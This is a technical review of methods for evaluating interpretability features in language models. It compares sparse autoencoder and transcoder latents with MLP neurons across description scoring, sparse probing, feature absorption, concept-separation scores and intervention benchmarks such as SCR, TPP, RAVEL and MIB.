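In a large-scale comparison, Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents were much more interpretable than neurons, even after top-k had made the neurons sparse. Ye and colleagues also found latents more interpretable, but in their study keeping only the ten strongest neurons closed most of the gap. Shabalin and Piotrowski also cite a follow-up by Paulo and others in which transcoders scored higher than SAE latents.

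The sort tests suggest that sampling accounts for part of this disagreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared sign-split neurons with Gemma Scope transcoder latents in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They recorded activations on ten million tokens and ran 500 trials for each configuration, using excerpts of up to 40 tokens around the peak activation. They chose the ten displayed excerpts in two ways:

- Under top sampling, they displayed the ten strongest activations.
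- Under quantile sampling, they sorted all the recorded excerpts by strength, split them into ten equal groups, and displayed one excerpt from each.

Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents under top sampling, but noticeably worse under quantile sampling. Depending on the sampling method, a researcher using the same model, features and judge could therefore report either that the two were about equal or that the transcoder was clearly better.

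The scores are close, but the test could easily miss a difference of three or four percentage points, because at an accuracy near 80%, 500 independent trials give each score a standard error of about 1.8 points. Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran no systematic human evaluation, so the result depends on one model's judgement of similarity.

The choice of k also matters under quantile sampling. A larger k admits weaker activations, so the neuron has to be coherent over a wider range. Under top sampling, k has no effect, because a neuron's ten strongest activations are the same for any reasonable k. Training has already cut off a transcoder latent's weak activity, so "the full range" means something different for latents than for neurons. A study that samples from the full range should therefore report the k it used.

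A neuron's weaker activations also carry information. Shabalin and Piotrowski took up to 4,096 of the strongest activations for each of 50 neurons and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group them by which other neurons were active at the same time. In a sort test between clusters of the same neuron, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned excerpts to the right cluster 93% of the time. One neuron responded to "red", "transparent", "display" and "redirect", among other words, and its activations fell into recognisable groups.

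Grouping the activations by transcoder latents instead of by k-means gave 94% for one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders, and 79% and 87% for two from Gemma Scope. So in this test, simple k-means clustering of neuron activity separated a neuron's meanings about as well as the best transcoder. The judge may have relied on a word shared by the excerpts in a cluster, so the result shows that the clusters differ but not that the model treats each one as a concept.

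These results favour neurons for work that uses only strong activations, such as identifying the most active units on a prompt, but the evidence still favours learned latents when a description must hold wherever a feature is active. A good score of either kind doesn't prove that training gave the feature its meaning, because features of random models can also score fairly well.

### Problems that per-feature scores miss

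Even a well-sampled score is limited because it covers only one description of one feature at a time. Two works from late 2026 examine what such scores miss. Both study SAEs, so they concern the quality of learned features and of the scores themselves.

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool people use to check feature descriptions that language models have written and scored. They tried it on an SAE with 16,384 latents that reads the residual stream at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each latent had three descriptions, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each description had a detection, a fuzzing and an embedding score. Three experts inspected a sample of latents and sorted them into five categories. A classifier then extended each expert's labels to the remaining latents.

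One category, noisy activation, covers latents whose activating texts have no coherent pattern. The experts identified between 67% and 87% of these latents. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with fixed thresholds on the scores, but this method identified only 10% of the noisy latents and classified 58% as well explained.

The thresholds found more of the well-explained latents than the experts did, 84% compared with 55% to 75%. On macro-F1, which averages performance over the five categories, the thresholds scored 0.36, the individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, and all three experts combined scored 0.62.

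The 58% figure is good evidence that an incoherent latent can pass automated scoring, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often this happens in a whole dictionary. The threshold for a well-explained latent was an average score of 0.35, although guessing earns 0.5 on each metric. A stricter threshold might have rejected more of the noisy latents, but probably some good ones too. One of the researchers, working with Claude Opus 4.8, produced the reference labels for 233 latents, many of which the tool had selected because they were ambiguous.

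The estimates for the whole dictionary are also uncertain. The estimated share of well-explained latents ranges from 45% to 51%, and the share of noisy ones from 43% to 46%. Most of these labels came from the classifiers, whose macro-F1 on the reference set was only 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for labels the experts assigned by hand.

One pair of latents shows a fault that scoring features one at a time cannot detect. The first was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but for no apparent reason it was not active on "state". The second was active on "state". Each had an accurate description, and an expert noticed the arbitrary split only by reading the two sets of excerpts side by side. Such pairs were rare. In their final labels, the experts put between 18 and 57 latents in this category.

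Zhang and Wang start from the dictionary as a whole. Their atomic interpretable unit framework requires a set of features to work as a coordinate system for explanations, in which each concept has one feature and each feature has one concept. From this they derive five criteria:

- Each feature has a single meaning.
- No two features duplicate each other.
- The features cover all the relevant concepts.
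- No feature is dead.
- Only a few features are active on any input.

A description score bears mainly on the first criterion, and the usual practice of averaging it over features gives every feature equal weight. Features are far from equal in use. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%, although the dictionaries held thousands of latents. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of feature i on an input as

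ρᵢ = |hᵢ| / (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₘ|)

where h holds the activations of all m features. They rank features by average dominance, split them into quarters, and report the DAME score for each quarter.

Accuracy at ranking excerpts was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the other three quarters. About 65% of the SAEs scored lower on their most dominant features, and the gap persisted when Zhang and Wang lengthened the descriptions, matched features by how often they were active, and changed the explainer and the judge. The average effect is small. Even if the top quarter supplied all the activation, weighting by dominance would lower the average score by less than two points.

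For some designs it matters more:

| SAE design | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.9% | 65.9% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 58.0% | 57.9% |

BatchTopK leads JumpReLU by eight points on the plain average, but by less than three among the most dominant latents, which account for most of any explanation. Zhang and Wang suggest that the JumpReLU SAEs may show no deficit simply because their L0 was high.

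To score neurons in the same way, a researcher should replace |hᵢ| with the size of the neuron's contribution, |aᵢ|‖vᵢ‖.

The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant when the cosine between their decoder directions exceeded 0.7. Latents in the most dominant quarter had a median of 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

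In one SAE trained on Pythia-160M, for example, one latent was active on "the" (316 tokens) and another on possessives such as "whose" (57 tokens). Only seven tokens activated both, so the two latents could have different descriptions that were both accurate. Yet their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, and when Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations, the effects on its output had a cosine of 0.94. An accurate description of when a feature is active can therefore fail to show that another feature has nearly the same effect on the output.

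## Testing whether features detect known concepts

Unlike description tests, which start from a feature and look for words that fit it, sparse probing starts from a concept, such as positive sentiment. It uses labelled texts to test whether one feature, or a small group, distinguishes texts that have the concept from those that don't. The test needs no language model as judge and takes little compute. Karvonen and colleagues needed about three minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, after 15 minutes of preparation.

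### From labelled texts to a score

The researcher runs the model on positive examples, which have the concept, and on negative examples, which don't, and records every feature's activation. Each feature i then gets a ranking score:

sᵢ = |average of hᵢ over positive examples − average of hᵢ over negative examples|

The researcher keeps the k features with the highest scores, trains a linear classifier (usually logistic regression) on their activations alone, and measures its performance on new examples.

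With k = 1, the test is whether a single feature separates the two groups, while with k = 5 it is whether a few features can do so together. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. Neither detects "starts with L" well by itself, but a classifier that uses both does. A low score at k = 1 and a high one at k = 5 therefore suggest that the concept is present but divided among features. For one SAE with about 65,000 latents, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports an accuracy of 0.72 at k = 1 and 0.85 at k = 5.

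The ranking can also miss the best feature. For example, feature A might average 6 on positive examples and 5 on negative ones but vary widely within each group, while feature B is always close to 0.5 on positives and 0 on negatives. B is the better detector, but A scores higher. Karvonen and colleagues use this ranking because it had performed about as well as more complicated ones in earlier work.

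One benchmark of this kind has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions in biographies, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. It averages each latent's activation over all the tokens of a text. The sparse autoencoders tested scored within a narrow range, so the metric does little to distinguish one design from another.

### A larger test and a stronger baseline

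Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 datasets on subjects ranging from grammar to which sport an athlete plays. SAEBench now includes sae-probes, a metric based on their method. It uses a classifier with an L1 penalty, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty by testing several values on held-out training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics it audited.

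Unlike Karvonen and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues mostly use activations from the last token of each text. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

They mainly asked whether SAE latents help someone who wants the best classifier. For each dataset, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, on the full hidden state of Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, and trained other classifiers on 16 or 128 SAE latents. They then picked the method with the best validation score, once with the SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. This avoids crediting SAEs with wins that a researcher could identify only from the test results.

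The SAE classifiers had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. They also didn't improve average performance when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression when labels were deliberately wrong and when test data differed from the training data. The SAE classifier had no advantage in either case.

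An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that its baseline may have been too weak. The baseline took the maximum of each activation over all tokens, which suits sparse latents but not raw coordinates of the hidden state. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the maximum of each SAE latent over all tokens on 60 datasets, the SAE win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The win rate fell to 8.7% when they used a better method of combining tokens for the baseline.

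These results are evidence against using SAEs to build classifiers. They don't show that SAE latents are poor units of interpretation, because logistic regression on the full hidden state can learn any direction from the labels, while an SAE has to find its directions without labels. They also don't compare latents with individual neurons.

### Neurons against learned features

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with a baseline of individual units, a classifier that used k coordinates of the residual stream. The baseline scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and every SAE they tested clearly beat it. But residual coordinates have no special status in the architecture, so they are a weak stand-in for MLP neurons.

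The result is reversed for MLP neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the 113 tasks on eight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each with a published transcoder, and neurons matched or beat the transcoder on all eight. Their full results split neurons by sign and cover nine model-transcoder pairs, four of which appear here.

| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 |
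|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (narrower of two transcoders) | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

At k = 1, neurons scored 0.028 to 0.070 higher than the transcoders in the nine pairs. They did better on 70 to 87 of the 113 tasks, worse on 6 to 18, and tied on the rest. By k = 16, their lead had shrunk to 0.012 to 0.031.

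The neurons in this comparison may have been dense rather than top-k, which would explain part of their lead. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs also made better classifiers at a higher L0, meaning with more latents active per input. Rerunning the comparison with neurons and latents at equal L0 would show how much density contributes to the neurons' lead.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also chose the best layer for each task by its test score, which makes all the figures somewhat too high. Both sides of the comparison had the same layers to choose from, so this is unlikely to explain a lead on every model.

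### The bigram test

The transcoders did win consistently on one kind of task, detecting a bigram, a particular pair of adjacent words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger bigram test. From a billion tokens of web text, they took word pairs that occurred at least 3,000 times and kept the 1,500 whose words appeared together most often relative to their separate frequencies.

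Each pair has 1,600 positive examples and 1,600 negative ones. Half the negatives contain only the first word, and half contain only the second. A feature that responds to only one of the two words therefore cannot completely separate the positives from the negatives.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the classifiers on features from the first six layers, then added a check that ordinary sparse probing lacks. For each pair, they took the best feature and looked up the text that activated it most strongly in a general sample of web text. If the feature detects "social security", that text should contain that phrase.

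| Features | AUC by layer, k = 1 | AUC by layer, k = 8 | Strongest text contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

The paper contrasts the neurons' mean AUC of 0.988 with a match rate close to 0%. For Gemma 3 4B, an AUC that high fits only the classifiers with eight neurons, while the match rate describes single neurons, whose AUC was below 0.9. The contrast is therefore less extreme than it looks, but single neurons still separated the examples far better than chance while almost never having the word pair in the text that activated them most strongly.

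A neuron that fails to match a pair may still have been active on it, but something else activated the neuron more. This is likely given how often neurons are active. A pair that occurs 3,000 times in a billion tokens appears about once in 330,000 tokens. If 64 of 20,480 sign-split neurons are active on each token, the average neuron is active about 1,000 times in that stretch, so it cannot be a detector for that pair alone. With 262,144 latents and the same L0, the average is about 80 times, so a wide dictionary has more room for rare concepts.

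Greater width alone does not ensure a high match rate. A plain TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B, with the same width as the Matryoshka one, had a similar AUC but a match rate of only 2.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the difference to the training method more than to the quality of the features. Neurons can also do better than these figures suggest. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of neurons and uses only a few of them on each token. The match rate for neurons in those groups was 20.1%.

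### How a probe can succeed on the wrong feature

A probing score depends only on the texts in the dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 1.0 on "social security", about 0.6 on the negative examples, and 9 on cricket scores. If the dataset contains no cricket scores, a classifier with a threshold of 0.8 could identify "social security" almost perfectly. But someone who examined the neuron's strongest activations would find cricket scores, and would not call it a social security neuron.

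A feature can appear to detect a concept when it is responding to an artifact of how the dataset was built. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78, but it responds to strings of numbers. Another distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space.

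A feature can also be narrower than the concept. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase. A high score on the English test was therefore not enough to show that the latent detected living rooms rather than just the English words.

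A probe can also expose a bad description. The latent that best identified places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", which Kantamneni and colleagues judged to be wrong. So a good probing score is worth checking against the texts that activate the feature most strongly and against a second dataset. The description can then be compared with all three.

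### Feature absorption

Even when a latent represents a concept, it may fail to activate on some examples of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words that activate it with the share of its activations that are on S-words, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where a different latent, for variants of the word "short", was active.

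Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the "short" latent had taken over the main latent's role. They trained a linear classifier to find the "starts with S" direction in the model's activations. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other S-words, so it contributed about as much along the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally does.

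They prompted the model to name the word's first letter. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. Zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect after they removed the part of its direction that pointed along "starts with S". The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

SAE training rewards this arrangement. Let s and t be orthogonal directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose the word "short" produces the vector s + t. The SAE can represent this exactly in two ways:

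- With separate latents for s and t, two latents are active at strength 1, for a total activity of 2.
- With one merged latent along (s + t)/√2, one latent is active at strength √2, for a total activity of about 1.41.

The second solution has the same reconstruction error and a lower sparsity penalty, but it leaves a gap in the latent for s. In an artificial test with four known features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four perfectly when the features occurred independently, but the gap appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the width or sparsity did not remove it.

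Feature splitting divides a concept along a line that people can understand, such as between capital and small L, and a researcher can find both latents and use them together. Absorption instead leaves arbitrary gaps, which a researcher cannot find by examining the texts that activate the main latent.

### How to read an absorption score

Chanin and colleagues' original metric measures how much a suspected absorbing latent affects the model's spelling. This works only in early and middle layers, because the model later moves the information to another token. Karvonen and colleagues replace this step with a geometric measure. For each letter, they train a classifier on the model's activations and treat its direction as the concept's true direction. They use sparse probing to find the main latents, adding a second or third only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that harmless splitting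 of a concept across latents doesn't count as absorption.

For each token that the classifier gets right, they compute three quantities:

R = x · p, the amount of the concept in the model's activation vector x

M = the sum of hᵢ(dᵢ · p) over the main latents

A = the sum of hᵢ(dᵢ · p) over other latents that contribute positively

Here hᵢ is a latent's activation and dᵢ is its direction. The absorption score for that token is A / (A + M) if M is smaller than R, and zero otherwise. The final score is the average over tokens. SAEBench reports one minus this average, so that higher is better. Stricter settings ignore other latents whose directions are poorly aligned with p, and give the token a score of zero if the other latents' combined share of R is too small.

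Suppose that R is 10.

| Situation | M | A | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main latents represent the whole concept | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Other latents have absorbed part of it | 6 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Other latents have absorbed all of it | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| No latent represents the concept | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same score, although the first dictionary has an ideal feature for the concept and the last has none. Sparse probing always returns a best latent, even a poor one. In the last row, almost all of the concept is in the part of the activation vector that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Scores this close to zero are more likely when few features are active, or when strict settings exclude small contributions.

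The ratio M/R and the F1 score of the main latents resolve the ambiguity. M/R is 1 in the first row and 0.02 in the last, and the F1 score shows whether the main latents detect the letter at all. Anyone who scores neurons for absorption should report both, because the model's training has no sparsity penalty to reward absorption, and a low score may mean only that no neuron stands for a first letter. This matters for Ye and colleagues' absorption scores, which a later section examines with their probing results.

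Absorption worsened with width for every learned dictionary design that Karvonen and colleagues tested, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A wider dictionary may therefore have more specific latents but less complete general ones. The metric covers only first letters, so it is better evidence that absorption exists than of how common it is for other concepts.

### Separating several concepts at once

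Probing tests one concept at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared how well SAE latents and a model's own units separate a set of concepts, such as four parts of speech or 14 categories of encyclopedia article. The study appeared in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

They estimate the distribution of a unit's activations for each of k concepts, f₁ to fₖ, and let f̄ be the average of these distributions. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the unit's score is

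D = √(JSD / log₂ k), where JSD = H(f̄) − [H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ)] / k

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. A layer's score is the average of D over its units. The results for Gemma-2-2B favour the SAEs on all five datasets:

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
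|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Concepts also shared fewer units in the SAEs than in the base model. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech and measured how many appeared in all four lists. The overlap was about 38% in the base model and 18% in the smaller SAE.

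This is weaker evidence against neurons than it appears from the table. The base model's "neurons" in this study are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons after the nonlinearity. The score also favours sparse dictionaries, because any unit that is active for only one of the concepts automatically gets a 1, even if it is active on very few examples. If 30% of the smaller SAE's latents got this automatic 1 on parts of speech, and the rest were no better than the hidden-state coordinates, the SAE would score 0.54, almost exactly the reported value. A fairer comparison would set a minimum number of activations and report the automatic scores separately.

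A unit can also score highly without having a single meaning. A unit that activates at 2 on every noun and 5 on every verb responds to both, but its score would indicate perfect separation between them. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic. Like probing, the score requires labelled concepts, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) identifies this requirement as the score's main limitation.

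Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether better separation helps remove a concept from the model. Their score was the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. One method, which they call APP, weakens each activation according to how likely it is to belong to the target concept. With APP, SAEs scored higher than the base model in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers instead set the concept's most active units to zero, SAEs scored higher in only 19 of 40.

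## Testing whether changing a feature changes one concept and leaves others alone

A probe can show that a feature is active when a concept is present, but not that the model uses the feature. Intervention tests change the feature and measure the effects. If the feature represents a single concept, changing it should affect that concept and little else. These tests therefore have to measure both the intended effect and the side effects, and their results depend heavily on how a benchmark combines the two.

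### Repairing a biased classifier

In Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), researchers train a classifier on deliberately misleading data, then try to correct it by deleting features. One version uses short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training texts, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a linear classifier trained to separate the professions also learns to rely on gender. Its accuracy falls on a balanced test set, which has men and women in both professions.

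To repair it, the researcher trains another classifier to predict gender, finds the latents that contribute most to its output, and sets them to zero. If these latents represent gender and nothing else, the biased classifier has to rely on profession, and its accuracy should rise. The score is

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ceiling − A_biased)

where A_biased and A_ablated are the accuracies before and after the deletion, and A_ceiling is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the deletion raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 and the ceiling is 0.95, the score is 0.06 / 0.35 = 0.17. The deletion has closed 17% of the gap. Karvonen and colleagues use test sets of 1,000 texts, so in this example a net gain of ten correct answers is worth about 0.03.

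They add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the deletion, so that only the chosen latents change. The classifier then receives x minus the sum of hᵢdᵢ over the deleted latents, where hᵢ is a latent's activation and dᵢ its direction. If the classifier's weights are w, its output changes by

−Σ hᵢ(dᵢ · w)

This means the language model doesn't have to run again, so SCR takes little compute. It also means the test measures the effect on a classifier that the researcher trained, not on the model's own behaviour. Any information about gender that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the vector.

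A low score can mean that the deleted latents carried only part of the gender information, or that they also carried information about profession. Measuring how well the gender classifier works after the deletion would help distinguish these cases.

Karvonen and colleagues tried deleting between 5 and 500 latents and based their main results on 20, few enough to inspect by hand. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on Gemma-2-2B. Most other SAE designs did worse as they became wider, possibly because a wider SAE splits a concept among more latents. Matryoshka SAEs did not have the same advantage on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representations of professions and demographics.

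Fixing the number of deletions probably also favours sparse dictionaries over neurons. If thousands of neurons contribute to each vector, deleting 20 of them may remove only a small part of any concept. A comparison with neurons should therefore report the score at several numbers of deletions.

### Damaging one classifier and sparing the rest

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs only a dataset with several classes, such as five professions or five kinds of product, whereas SCR requires two labels that a researcher can correlate artificially. The researcher trains one classifier per class and finds the latents that contribute most to each. Deleting the latents for accountants, for example, should lower the accuracy of the accountant classifier without affecting the classifiers for architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers.

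Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of the classifier for class j, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the latents for class i have been deleted. Then

TPP = average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) where i = j, minus average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) where i ≠ j

If deleting a class's latents lowers the accuracy of its own classifier by 0.20 on average and that of the others by 0.02, the score is 0.18. A deletion scores 0 if it has no effect or damages all the classifiers equally. The formula printed in *SAEBench* has the opposite sign and would give −0.18 here, although the paper's text treats high scores as good. Anyone who reimplements the metric from the paper may need to reverse the sign.

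TPP scores were highest for SAEs with an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range, while SCR scores showed no such pattern. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in one latent. The two metrics have closely related designs, so this difference is a reason to be cautious about both. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited both metrics and rejected them.

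### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL uses the language model's own output to test whether a researcher can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

In the SAEBench version, the researcher runs the model on a text about Paris and a text about Tokyo and encodes both with the SAE. A mask m, with one entry per latent, determines which latents take their values from Tokyo:

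h′ = m ⊙ h(Tokyo) + (1 − m) ⊙ h(Paris)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The researcher decodes h′, puts the result back into the model at the last token of "Paris", and lets the model continue. After a successful edit, the model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" and "People in Paris speak" with "French".

RAVEL gives two scores:

- The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model switches to the new value.
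- The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the model keeps its original answer.

The final disentanglement score is their average. A high isolation score alone isn't evidence of disentanglement, because an edit that has no effect also leaves every other attribute unchanged. Averaging doesn't fully solve this problem.

| Edit | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
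| Has no effect | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Copies every attribute of Tokyo | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Usually changes the country, seldom anything else | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A disentanglement score of 0.55 could therefore come from an edit that almost never works. Scores are easier to judge against 0.50 than against zero, and a published comparison should report the cause and isolation scores separately. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a supervised method that learns new directions as well as a mask, and that score is a practical upper reference point.

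The test covered cities and Nobel Prize winners, using the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model was most accurate. The mask was trained on 7,000 examples, half rewarding changes to the target concept and half rewarding leaving the others unchanged. Its entries start as fractions and become effectively binary during training. Huang and colleagues originally chose latents with a linear probe, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

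With a trained mask, the test shows whether some set of latents can change the attribute cleanly. The score doesn't depend on the size of the set, so a good result doesn't necessarily mean that one latent represents "country". SCR and TPP are stricter because they limit the number of latents and require that deleting them removes the concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that editing a few important latents can change a model's answer even when many other latents also encode the concept.

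Unlike in SCR, they leave out the reconstruction error, because including it often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. The edited vector therefore lacks whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and a poor reconstruction can itself change the answers. A neuron baseline needs the same treatment. A later section examines the RAVEL and SCR scores that Ye and colleagues reported for neurons.

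The unlearning test also edits the running model. It selects latents that are active on texts about hazardous biology but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and on unrelated subjects such as geography and history. Karvonen and colleagues try 16 settings, discard those that bring accuracy on the unrelated questions below 0.99, and report the lowest remaining accuracy on the biology questions. They count only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit in every ordering of the choices. Gemma-2-2B performed well enough to use only one of the available test sets, and SAEs from the last layers tested had almost no effect, so the test provides little evidence about most of a dictionary.

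### Matching a causal model of the task

RAVEL tests facts about an entity. The causal-variable track of MIB extends the idea to the intermediate steps of a computation. It starts from a causal model, a small program that a researcher proposes to explain how the language model solves a task. The track then tests whether features of the language model play the same role as a variable in that program.

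For two-digit addition, the proposed program adds the ones digits, stores a carry of 0 or 1, and uses the carry to calculate the tens digit. The test is called an interchange intervention, and Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with two sums:

1. The base input is 17 + 25. The ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. The counterfactual input is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0.
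3. In the causal model, the researcher runs 17 + 25 with the carry from the other sum. The answer becomes 32.
4. In the language model, the researcher runs 17 + 25 with the proposed carry features set to their values from the other sum.

If the language model also answers 32, the two interventions match. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs on which they match. It tests cause and isolation together, because the right answer depends on changing the carry and keeping both pairs of digits.

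The same procedure can test any kind of feature. With h_b and h_c for the vectors from the base and counterfactual inputs, the edited vector is

h′ = F⁻¹(m ⊙ F(h_c) + (1 − m) ⊙ F(h_b))

where F converts a vector into features and F⁻¹ converts it back. For plain dimensions, F changes nothing. For an SAE, it is the encoder, with the decoder as an approximate inverse. Mueller and colleagues train the mask m on examples of the task, so even the unsupervised features have supervised selection. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the supervision goes further. DAS learns the directions themselves, by searching for a subspace in which swapping values produces the answers that the causal model predicts.

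For multiple-choice questions, the proposed program first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. To separate these steps, Mueller and colleagues use pairs of questions that differ in both the position of the right answer and the letters. For example, the base question might label its choices A to D, while in the counterfactual question the right answer is second and labeled K. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer B to the base question, while swapping in its answer letter should make the model answer K.

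The table gives accuracies in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. ARC is a set of grade-school science questions.

| Variable | DAS | Plain dimensions | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position, ARC | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
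| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features were no better than plain dimensions. In all 16 of their comparisons on Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B, SAE features had a lower average across layers than plain dimensions, by 1 to 14 points. At the best layer, SAE features led in three of the 16, each time by one point. DAS had a higher average than plain dimensions in 15 of the 16.

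Small differences in these figures are weak evidence. The public test set for the simple multiple-choice task has only 50 questions. The city task has 1,000 test examples, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. But the larger gaps on ARC, which has more than 1,000 test questions, are unlikely to be noise.

The amount of training data may explain part of the SAE deficit. An SAE mask has many more entries than a mask over plain dimensions, so it may need more examples. SAE features trailed by 9 to 14 points on ARC, which has about 2,250 training examples, but by only 1 to 4 points on the city task, which has 100,000. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data. Reconstruction error could also contribute, and a rerun should report whether it adds the error back.

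On the city task, half of the prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one, so an edit with no effect would score about 50%. For country, SAEs averaged 49% on Gemma-2 and 50% on Llama-3.1, which is no better than that, and plain dimensions reached only 53% on both models.

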